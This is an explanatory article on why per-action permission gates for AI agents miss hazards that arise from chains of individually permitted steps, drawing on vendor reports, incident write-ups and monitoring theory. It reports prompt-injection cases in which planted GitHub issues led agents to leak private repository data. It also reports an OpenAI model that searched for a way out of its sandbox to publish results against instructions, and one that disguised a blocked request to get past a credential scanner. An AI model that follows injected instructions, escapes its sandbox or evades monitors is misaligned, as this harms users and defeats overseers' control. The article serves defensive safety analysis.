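# Hazards from chains of individually permitted AI agent actions, and what systems-theoretic hazard analysis can find

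## How are an AI agent's actions checked one at a time?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools in a loop. The software around the model carries out its commands, such as editing a file, querying a database, or sending an email, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. Some commands do irreversible damage, so developers add a per-action gate, which checks one proposed action at a time before it runs. The gate permits the action, blocks it, or escalates it, usually to the user. A permitted action is one that the gate let through, and it may still be unsafe.

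*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model plans and decides whether to call a tool. If it does, the tool's result goes back into the model's input, and the model plans again. The paper's example is a calendar agent with tools that list events, change an event and send an email. To resolve a scheduling clash, the agent might list the day's events, move one meeting, read the confirmation and then email the people invited. Each tool call is an action, and the trajectory is the ordered record of the actions and their results.

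Actions change the world outside the model. The state is the condition of that world at a given moment, including the effects of earlier actions. Most of the state has no bearing on whether a particular action is safe at that moment, and the part that does is the context. For example, the command `git reset --hard` discards edits that a programmer has not yet committed to a project's history. It is harmless when there are no uncommitted edits, but the same command can destroy an afternoon's work when there are. The trajectory does not contain the whole state. If a colleague deleted a file last week, the trajectory does not record the deletion unless the agent has looked.

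### Lists and sandboxes

The simplest way to check an agent's actions is to compare each one with a list of rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine, users and their employers can write allow, ask and deny rules. The program compares a proposed command with the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. The first match determines whether it refuses the command, asks the user or runs it, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule.

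This gate checks only the text of the current command, not the commands before it. The program splits compound commands into their parts, so permission for one part does not extend to the others. But it matches text quite literally, so a rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox when the restriction must hold.

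A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs, however the command is worded. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default setup for its coding agent, Codex, in which the operating system confines writing to the project folder and temporary directories and keeps the network off. A command that stays within those limits runs without approval. Codex's gate is the approval request that a command triggers when it needs more access. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI also applies lists to network addresses, allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains.

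### Asking the user

Traditionally, the developer decides on any call that the lists don't settle. A prompt in Claude Code shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can answer yes, no, or yes with a standing rule for similar commands, and can add a comment for the agent. The prompt shows only the current call, so a developer who wants to consider what happened earlier has to remember it or scroll up.

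People get tired of approving actions one at a time. Users accept 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate proves little by itself, since most prompts concern harmless commands. The 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude Code presents for approval is more informative, because it shows that users do push back on some questions.

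Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

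A vendor ran this study on a feature it was about to switch on by default, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad approval had no consequences for them. They would probably read more closely on their own production database. Low stakes don't explain the decline within sessions as easily, because the stakes were the same at the fifth prompt as at the fiftieth. The decline could instead reflect who was left, if the testers who got through fifty prompts were fast clickers from the start.

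Independent evidence comes from code review, a slower check in which a person judges an agent's finished change instead of a single command. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Line-by-line comments fell by 22% from the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months, so general leniency does not explain the pattern. Better code from the agents might explain it, as Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They do not claim to have shown a cause, though the shift followed each reviewer's accumulated experience more closely than calendar time.

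Fatigue also leads people to loosen or turn off permission checks. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written their own allow rules for shell commands, and that 43% had rules broad enough to let through anything a Python or Node interpreter can run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that begins with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that launches a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

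### A second model as the judge

Both companies now let a model review actions in the user's place. Claude Code calls this auto mode, and new interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in it by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action is checked in a fixed order. The user's own rules come first and decide most of the actions they match. File reads and edits inside the project folder are then allowed without review, except for a few protected paths. Nearly everything else, in practice shell commands and network operations, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether the action may run.

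Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. A fast filter returns a single word, "block" or "allow", and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower second stage, where the classifier reasons before deciding. If an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule it broke, and looks for another way to do the job.

The classifier reads an edited history. In requests sent by Claude Code, this history includes the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the project's standing instructions. It omits the agent's own prose and the tool results. Anthropic cut the prose because an agent could use it to argue for a bad decision, and the tool results because attackers plant instructions in them. Versions that included both also did worse on Anthropic's test set.

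The drawback is that the classifier has a record of the agent's actions but little of their results. If a command fails and prints an error, the classifier's input doesn't include the error. Anthropic has filled some of these gaps. For example, before `git reset --hard` and similar commands, Claude Code checks for uncommitted work and passes the result to the classifier.

The session's history affects the classifier's verdicts. An agent may delete jobs it created earlier in the session, but deleting someone else's job counts as destructive. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier enforces that boundary from then on. But it finds the boundary by rereading the conversation at each check, and the user's message can be lost when Claude Code compacts a long session. Anthropic advises using a deny rule for any boundary that must hold.

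OpenAI made the opposite choice about tool results. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as of mid-2026. A separate reviewer agent receives the exact request and a compact transcript with user messages, relevant tool calls and their outputs. The reviewer can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It returns a decision with a rationale and can include a risk level. Under OpenAI's policy, the reviewer refuses critical risks and allows high-risk actions only with enough authorisation from the user. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

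So the Codex reviewer can read the error message that Claude Code's classifier never gets. It judges far fewer actions, however, because only requests to cross the sandbox boundary reach it. A command that deletes ordinary files inside the project folder runs unreviewed. Both systems, then, give the judge some history, and both use it to decide about one action, the next one. (Claude Code makes a partial exception for subagents, helpers to which the main agent delegates work. The classifier reviews a subagent's work when it finishes, but at that point it can only attach a warning.)

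The published error rates also come from the vendors. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, Anthropic found that the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, they missed 17%, or about nine actions, so the true rate could easily be half as high or nearly double. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request but had never mentioned overwriting its history. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of the same general kind. Anthropic also concedes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that risky actions may pass when the agent does not know enough about its environment.

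### Why check single actions?

Both companies keep most actions away from the slow reviewer, largely because the agent has to wait for its verdict. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied 7. The agent then continued by a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. A mistaken block does little harm, since it usually leads to one retry and leaves the rest of the task intact.

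Rules about single actions are also easy to write and inspect. A security team can read "never force-push" and know roughly what it forbids, but a rule about the combined effect of a week of commands is much harder to write in a settings file. After an accident, somebody can also trace a decision about one action to the rule or user that allowed it. Claude Code lists each permission rule with the file it comes from, and an approval that a user gives in conversation normally covers only the action it names. Codex can log each tool decision with its source, either the configuration or the user.

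Checking actions one at a time suited assistants that did a few things and then reported back. OpenAI writes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that for models that work alone for hours or weeks, monitoring individual actions "no longer suffices" to track where the whole run is heading. It has since added a monitor that reads such a model's entire trajectory.

### Loss and hazard

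Safety engineers use the standard terms "loss" and "hazard" to describe what a gate is supposed to prevent. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. The *STPA Handbook*'s definition, reproduced by the Eclipse Foundation, covers harm to anything they value, including human life, property and the environment. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions; Thomas (2013) gives nearly the same definition.

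Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for a hazard analysis method called systems-theoretic process analysis, uses a nuclear power plant to explain the difference between a hazard and the harm it can lead to. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers can control the release but not those conditions, so the release is the hazard, even when the wind blows out to sea. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to enter. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because an aircraft has to fly to do its job. For a software agent, confidential files in a publicly readable folder would be a hazard, whether or not a stranger ever opens them.

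Suppose a company gives an agent the routine upkeep of a database. The agent may take snapshots (copies of the data at one moment), delete snapshots older than 7 days, and delete tables that nothing has read for 30 days. A gate checks each command against those limits. One table holds tax records that the accounts department needs once a quarter, and nobody has opened it for over a month. Backups have been failing silently, so the newest snapshot of that table is 9 days old, and the older ones are already gone. The agent proposes to delete the 9-day-old snapshot, and the gate permits it because the snapshot is past the 7-day limit. The agent then proposes to delete the tax table, and the gate permits that too because nothing has read the table for 30 days. Either deletion alone would have left one copy of the records, but the two together leave none.

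## How can steps that are each permitted add up to harm?

When the agent in the database example proposed to delete the tax table, the gate had the date on which somebody last read the table but not the number of remaining copies of the tax records, which would have shown the danger. In other multi-step hazards, too, the fact that makes a step dangerous lies outside what the gate checks. It can be where a piece of text came from, what has changed since the agent last looked, a running total, a deadline, a step that nobody took, or something another agent did. A real accident can involve several of these.

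### Gate errors

Some long runs end in harm for the simpler reason that the gate permits a step it should have refused. Suppose a gate misses 5% of bad steps, and each miss is independent of the others. If an agent proposes 14 bad steps in a run, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. The steps need not be related, since each does its damage alone. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for its own classifier, four bad steps are enough to push that chance above 50%.

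Independence is a strong assumption. If a single blind spot causes all the misses and the 14 steps are all of one kind, the gate catches all of them or none, and the chance of a leak stays at 5%. An agent that learns from each refusal raises the chance of a leak, because its later attempts are more likely to succeed than its first.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to reinforcement-learning agents that run without anyone resetting their surroundings. If ε_t is the chance that step t puts the agent in a state it cannot return from, the chance that it has not yet entered such a state is the product of (1 − ε_t) over the steps so far. This product goes to zero if the risk per step stays above some fixed positive level, but if the risk shrinks fast enough for the ε_t to have a finite sum, the agent may never get stuck. The paper's conclusion that such agents inevitably get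 stuck unless they can avoid irreversible hazards completely is therefore slightly too strong.

Gate error caused the harm if a flawless gate, receiving the same input and applying the same policy, would have prevented it. This test distinguishes gate error from the six mechanisms below. In the database example, a flawless gate would still permit both deletions because both were within the limits, so gate error was not the cause.

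### Combination

An agent reads a salary spreadsheet because its user wants a summary. Later it posts a progress update on a public forum and includes a figure from the spreadsheet. For the first action, the gate receives the name of a file that the agent may read. For the second, it receives the text of the update and the name of a site where the agent may post, but no information about where the figure came from.

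No attacker is necessary. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The calendar agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to the colleagues includes details of the appointment. A filter on outgoing email might catch this, but it would have to infer from the appointment's title that the matter is private. (This is a constructed illustration, and no gate judged the steps.)

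*GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates the same thing with real tools. Many agents reach GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, through a connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving tools to agents. The company's researchers set up an account with one public repository, or code project, and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, or bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent. Acting as the account's owner, they then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions into the private repositories, and opened a pull request, or proposed change, on the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the owner's plan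 to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The user's account allowed every call in this chain, and the connector had no bug for GitHub to fix. It is less clear whether the user meaningfully approved each call. Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It does not specify which setting its researchers used. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the leak if they check and approve actions carefully. A careful check would probably catch the salary, which would look odd in a public pull request, but one of the private projects was called Jupiter Star, and a reader who doesn't know where that name came from has no reason to object to it.

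In a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Each is useful by itself, and an owner may grant them on different days for different jobs. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. To enforce this limit, the gate needs a record of which repository the agent has already used in the session. The limit also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories.

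The same kind of leak happened again in July 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that starts an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security firm Noma hid instructions in an issue that read like a request from a sales executive. Once GitHub's automation had assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files (introductory pages) of a public and a private repository and posted them in a public comment. This case is partly gate error because, according to InfoQ (2026), GitHub had guardrails against this outcome and the wording of the issue got past them.

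### Order and timing

Suppose an agent has to copy customer files into a new public folder and make that folder private. If it copies the files first, they are open to everyone until the next command runs. Making the folder private first prevents this exposure. Both orders use the same two commands, so a gate that allows each command allows either order. To distinguish between them, the gate would need the folder's access setting at the moment of copying.

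Even when an agent takes steps in the right order, a check can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent opens an invoice, finds the supplier's account number correct, and a few seconds later pays the invoice from the file. If someone swaps the file in between, the money goes to a different account. The payment request that reaches the gate doesn't show that the file has changed since the agent checked it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

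In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such gaps in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks for agents. They took the 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two tool calls and marked by hand those in which a later call relies on something an earlier call read. They found a possible gap in 56 of the 66. These gaps are only opportunities for harm, because the data may not change during them, and in one test environment they lasted 1.7 seconds on average. Still, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cites later work that found the same kind of gap in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

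Lilienthal and Hong also tried to detect the gaps automatically, using the tools' descriptions to label pairs of tools as risky. The method caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. They attributed the poor result to missing context, because when they labelled by hand they had also used the user's request and the agent's plan.

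The best-documented failure of this kind involved ordinary automation, not an AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. DynamoDB, a database service, depends on a directory of network addresses. Programs called Enactors update the directory by applying plans, each of which replaces the last. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor made this check and then ran into unusual delays, during which another Enactor applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor then overwrote that plan with its own old one. The other Enactor's clean-up routine, which deletes plans many generations out of date, then deleted the old plan even though it was now in force. This removed all the service's addresses from the directory,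 and customers could not open new connections for almost three hours.

In this case every step had passed its check. The slow Enactor's plan was newer than the one in force when the Enactor checked, and it was many generations old by the time the clean-up routine deleted it. Flawless checks, run at the same moments on the same facts, would have given the same results.

### Accumulation

Suppose a customer-service agent is allowed to grant refunds of up to $100 each, and it grants 400 refunds of $90, for a total of $36,000. Each refund passes the permission check because it is below the limit, and the check doesn't track the running total.

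Some gates receive part of the history, which helps to a limited extent. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) is a language model that judges each call before it runs. It receives the user's request, the complete arguments of the proposed call and up to 20 earlier steps. In the refund case, such a guard could add up at most 21 refunds (the proposed one and 20 earlier ones), or $1,890, so it couldn't determine that the agent had exceeded a daily limit of $2,000. It might well find 20 refunds in a row suspicious, however.

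The remedy is to check the quantity that matters. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The paper defines failure as a balance below that amount, whatever the text of the purchase requests. With $3,000 in the account and living costs of $2,200, the assistant can make five purchases of $150. The sixth would leave only $2,100, though the request for it may be identical to the first. Some quantities are much harder to track than a bank balance, such as how much a hospital's agent has revealed about one patient over a year of separate answers.

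The Amazon outage had an accumulation problem too. Load balancers spread traffic over many servers, and automatic health checks kept taking parts of them out of service, which left some applications with too little capacity. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Gate error also contributed, because some of the checks failed on healthy equipment.

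### Loss of safe options

A company asks an agent to move its files to a new host. The agent is allowed to cancel the old contract once it has rented a replacement. At noon it rents a new server and cancels the old contract. The cancellation can't be reversed, and the old server will shut down at midnight. At 6 p.m. the agent starts copying the files, which takes nine hours and so had to start by 3 p.m. Every file still exists at 6 p.m., but the company will lose some of them whatever the agent does. The gate that checks each action correctly confirmed that a replacement existed when the agent cancelled the contract, and copying files is permitted. But the gate had no information about the shutdown time or how long the copy would take.

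Pandya and colleagues give this a precise form with tools from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft. Let ℓ(s) be the distance between a state s and failure, with a negative value once failure has occurred. The value of a state is then

V(s) = max over policies of (min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t)),

where a policy is a way of choosing actions and s_t is the state t steps later. In words, V(s) is the closest that the agent ever comes to failure if it starts from s and does everything it can to avoid it. The safe set contains the states where V(s) is zero or more. At 6 p.m. in the hosting example, ℓ is still positive and V is already negative. A check on present damage measures ℓ, but the danger shows only in V. In practice nobody can compute V from the true state of the world, so Pandya and colleagues compute it from a representation built out of the agent's observations.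 If those leave out the cancellation date, V comes out wrong.

Examining the present state more closely doesn't necessarily help either. *REVERSAL-BENCH* gives the example of an object that has fallen to the floor outside a robot's reach. Nothing changes from one moment to the next, just as when an object is lying where it belongs, so a classifier that compares successive states cannot tell the two situations apart.

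Once an agent has left the safe set, refusing its next action no longer prevents the harm. Pandya and colleagues point out that refusal can even cause it, as when an agent driving a car at speed towards an obstacle declines to steer. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, build a filter on the assumption that the agent can always end the task safely by halting and handing over to a person, unless the harm has already happened. Under that assumption, an agent can't run out of safe options. The assumption is reasonable for a file-system sandbox like the one in their tests, but false for the hosting contract.

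Amazon's automation got stuck in a related way. Once the live plan was gone, the system was left in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, and staff had to repair it by hand.

### Omission

The calendar agent moves a meeting and stops, without telling the people invited. Doshi and colleagues require the agent to email every attendee after each change to an event. The gate checks only the call that changes the event, which is acceptable, because the agent never makes a call to send the emails. There is also no obvious moment at which the gate should flag the omission, since the agent might be about to send them. To catch an omission, a check needs a list of duties and an event, such as a deadline or the end of the run, at which an unfulfilled duty counts as a failure.

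Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call such duties obligations. An agent may legitimately use a secret key for a task and then fail to remove it afterwards. In a real run, they had an agent add a "Remember me" option to the login page of Rdiffweb, a web application for managing backups. The agent changed the login code, and the tests of the new function passed, but it finished without writing the check that makes the server reject expired sessions. As a result, an old login cookie still worked after it should have expired.

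They also examined runs in which agents had written working code. Of the runs by the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% contained unfulfilled obligations and 30.00% contained forbidden actions. This split calls for some caution because a language model assigned the labels, and the same piece of code can be described as an omission ("did not write the expiry check") or as a forbidden action ("wrote an insecure login"). The secret key example is clearer because every action the agent took in it was correct.

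Omissions also arise when a protective step fails. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) studies runs in which the agent then finds another way to do the job and completes the task without the protection. Suppose the service that encrypts a backup times out, and the agent uploads the backup unencrypted. No attacker is involved, and developers want agents to find ways round failed tools. Here the gate at least receives a later action, the upload, that it could refuse. To do so, it would need information showing that encryption was supposed to come first and had failed.

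A gate can itself cause an omission. If it lets an agent move a meeting but blocks the email about the change, the meeting moves without the attendees being told.

### Several agents or sessions

One agent exports a customer list to a shared folder so that an analyst can work on it. Later, a different agent, asked to publish the analyst's charts, turns the whole folder into a public web page. This resembles the salary leak, except that neither agent's trajectory contains both steps. A monitor that reads an agent's complete history would catch the salary figure moving from the spreadsheet to the forum, but here it would have to read both agents' histories or inspect the folder's contents. The same problem arises between two sessions of a single agent if the second starts without a record of the first.

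In the Amazon outage, the slow Enactor and the clean-up routine belonged to separate processes, which Amazon had made independent so that one could keep running if another failed. Neither process's checks covered the other's current progress.

Information also went missing between setups when a coding agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineering. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The school's founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud systems from a written description. Tom's Hardware explains that he had forgotten to supply the state file, in which Terraform records what already exists. The automation then treated the real system as duplicates that were safe to remove, and the agent destroyed years of course data along with the recovery snapshots.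 Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, presents the accident as the result of individually reasonable decisions. But he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission checks, so none of its steps had been checked. A rule requiring his approval before every Terraform destroy command would at least have given him a chance to stop it.

### OpenAI's long-running model

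In July 2026 OpenAI reported that testing a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods had led it to look beyond single actions. The model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, and staff had limited, monitored access to it. When a sandbox blocked earlier models, they would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying.

In one incident, an AI agent was being evaluated on a task based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit a pull request on GitHub, and the agent followed those. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one, and published its result. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later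 record entries cite it.

In the other incident, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to get their private solutions from the evaluation's backend. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised what it was doing, and wrote in its comments and reasoning that this was to get past the scanner.

OpenAI concluded that each step in such a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve, and that a persistent model can learn an approval system's blind spots. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) similarly argues that judging a step in isolation can miss danger, because the evidence may be scattered across earlier requests, tool results and the changes they caused.

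Both incidents are closer to gate errors than to clean cases of permitted steps adding up to harm. The sandbox should have held, and a flawless scanner would have refused the disguised attempt as it had refused the open one. Persistence makes gate errors more likely, because an agent that keeps going for an hour may test the gate dozens of times instead of giving up after one refusal. The scanner incident still supports OpenAI's conclusion, because anyone who had seen the blocked attempt would have been suspicious of the next one, whereas a check on single actions doesn't take earlier attempts into account.

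OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better, after finding that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer. It also gave users a better view of what a session was doing and added the monitor that reads the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

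To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. One miss was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out before it ran. OpenAI doesn't report a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, and it notes that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same action again.

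## What can a check on single actions guarantee, and what can it not?

The gate in the database example would have blocked the second deletion if it had counted the remaining copies of the tax records. A gate's guarantees depend on what it reads, which gives three kinds of gate. An action-only gate reads only the proposed action a, so its verdict is a function g(a). A state gate also reads the current state s of the environment, so its verdict is g(s, a). A history gate reads the action and the history h, which includes the current state and everything before it, so its verdict is g(h, a).

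Real products mix the three kinds of gate. A deny rule in Claude Code is an action-only gate. When Claude Code looks for uncommitted work before `git reset --hard`, the check also uses a fact about the state. The model reviewers in Claude Code and Codex are history gates, but they receive only part of the history.

### Forbidding a pair of actions

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that a program must not send a message after it has read a file. The program may read files, and it may send messages before it reads one. An action-only gate can't enforce this rule. Its decision g(a) depends only on the action, so if it permits a message before the agent reads the file, it also permits the same message afterward. The gate lets through every sequence of individually permitted actions, so it can prevent sending after reading only by banning all reading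 or all sending.

A state gate can enforce such a rule only if the earlier action changes the state that the gate checks. Deleting a snapshot changes the number of copies, so a gate that counts copies can protect the tax records. Reading a file usually changes nothing, in which case the gate receives the same input whether or not the agent has read the file.

The remedy is to store a note of what happened. Schneider's monitor for the file rule has two internal states, "no file read" and "file read". The first read moves the monitor to "file read", where it accepts no message. One stored bit is therefore enough to enforce this rule, whatever else the program has done. In general, a history gate amounts to a state gate whose state includes the gate's own notes. *ActGov* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls, works this way. Its monitor evaluates only a finite set of records drawn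 from the agent's history, such as a note that an obligation is still pending.

Other rules need data from earlier actions, as well as whether those actions happened. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, consider a user who tells an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A list of allowed tools has to include the one that sends money, and it then permits any amount to any account. Limits on the tool's arguments don't solve this, because nobody knows the right recipient and amount until the agent has read the list of transactions. A history gate can require the agent to read that list first, and then permit a payment only if the recipient appears in it as a sender and the amount appears in it too.

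Tiffany and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, built a system that uses a language model to write such rules for each task and then enforces them on every call. They assessed it against an attacker who fully controls the agent. The rules excluded 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, where lists of allowed tools excluded about half as many. Using history therefore helped a good deal. Some of the remaining attacks are unavoidable because exact rules can't fully capture meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

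A history gate also has to recognise the relevant events. One rule in *Tether* (2026) forbids an agent to upload a file that it copied from a sensitive table and has not rewritten since. This is easy to state when copying and writing are separate tools with named arguments. When the agent does everything through a general command line, each event is a string, and the rule can only approximate the intention. Schneider makes the same point about his file rule, which works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including any buried deep in the system. The rule against `git push` that misses `git -C . push` fails for this reason, and recording more history wouldn't fix it.

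### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider studied monitors that observe a program's steps, keep a record of them and halt the program when its next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that forbid some "bad thing" from happening. A run that breaks such a rule does so within a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo the violation.

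The argument depends on the monitor being unable to predict what the program will do next. If a run is unacceptable so far but one more step would make it acceptable, the program might stop before taking that step, so the monitor must prevent the run from getting this far. An enforceable rule must therefore reject a run as soon as its beginning is bad, whatever might follow. It must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps, because otherwise the monitor would never halt some bad runs.

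An agent's gate usually blocks one action and lets the agent try something else, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. This difference matters little here because, as Schneider notes, notifying the program instead of halting it would not let a monitor enforce any more rules.

Safety properties include most of what people want from a gate, such as "no message after reading a file" or a limit on total spending. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts Schneider's result to agents whose actions carry data such as names and amounts. One example is a daily cap on the total an agent may transfer to any one recipient. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would push the counter over the cap. A similar counter would stop the customer-service agent that grants 400 refunds of $90.

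Ray's guarantee assumes the gate's information is correct. A counter can add up transfers exactly, but a rule against emailing personal data to outsiders requires a judge to decide whether a text contains personal data. That judge makes errors, and its error rates limit how reliable the guarantee is.

**Required actions.** No monitor of this kind can force a program to act. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can refuse every step except delivering the service, but the seller can stop without delivering it. The same goes for the calendar agent that moves a meeting and doesn't tell the attendees. A gate could block every later call except the emails to attendees, but the agent could end its run without sending them.

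Ray requires a gate to enforce a rule without changing any run that already complies with it. No gate can do this for the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate permits a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't reverse the payment. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. Without Ray's requirement, a gate could satisfy the rule by blocking all payments. A monitor that could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but a gate has to permit or block each action before the next one.

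A deadline turns the duty into a safety property, because once the deadline passes, the failure is definite. Schneider shows that this still doesn't make it enforceable. His example is a rule against making anyone wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, halting does satisfy the rule. For example, if an agent must email the attendees within five steps of moving a meeting, a monitor can prevent a violation by halting the agent at step four, but the attendees still turn up at the wrong time.

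**Information flow.** Suppose an agent that has read the salary spreadsheet posts "The review is on schedule". Whether the post reveals anything about the salaries depends on what the agent would have posted if the salaries had been different. If it would have written "The review is delayed" whenever the total exceeded the budget, a reader who knows this can infer from the post that the total is within budget. Even a complete record of this run doesn't settle whether the post leaks, because it doesn't show what the agent would have posted with other salaries. In Schneider's terms, information flow is not a property of single runs, and a monitor that observes one run can't block exactly the runs that leak.

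Monitors can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "no message after reading a file", but that rule also blocks every innocent message sent after a file is read. Looser rules can let leaks through. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker-controlled agent could still signal information through the order of its permitted calls.

None of these limits comes from acting on one step at a time. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), also decides about a single call. It adds the proposed call to the record of the run so far and tests whether the longer record still obeys the rules, so it can refuse a call if the agent hasn't yet used the authentication tool. Such a gate can forbid the pair of actions that an action-only gate has to let through. As *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes, even ordinary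 hand-written rules can check a finite history if somebody writes enough custom code, though the result is hard to audit or reuse. What limits a gate on permitted pairs is what it reads. (The record also has to survive from one session to the next, and many monitors start each run with an empty one.)

### A safe next state is not enough

Suppose a state gate has perfect information and permits an action only if the next state involves no loss. It can still permit an action that makes a later loss unavoidable. For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate, so it needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. If the driver brakes 45 m from the wall, the car stops with 5 m to spare. If the driver instead holds the speed for one more second, the car is then 25 m from the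 wall. The gate permits this because the car hasn't hit anything, but even with full braking from that point, the car will hit the wall at about 12 m/s.

At 25 m from the wall, the gate permits another second at full speed, because the car will still be 5 m short of the wall. At 5 m it refuses, but no safe action is left, because even with the brakes on the car covers 17.5 m in the next second.

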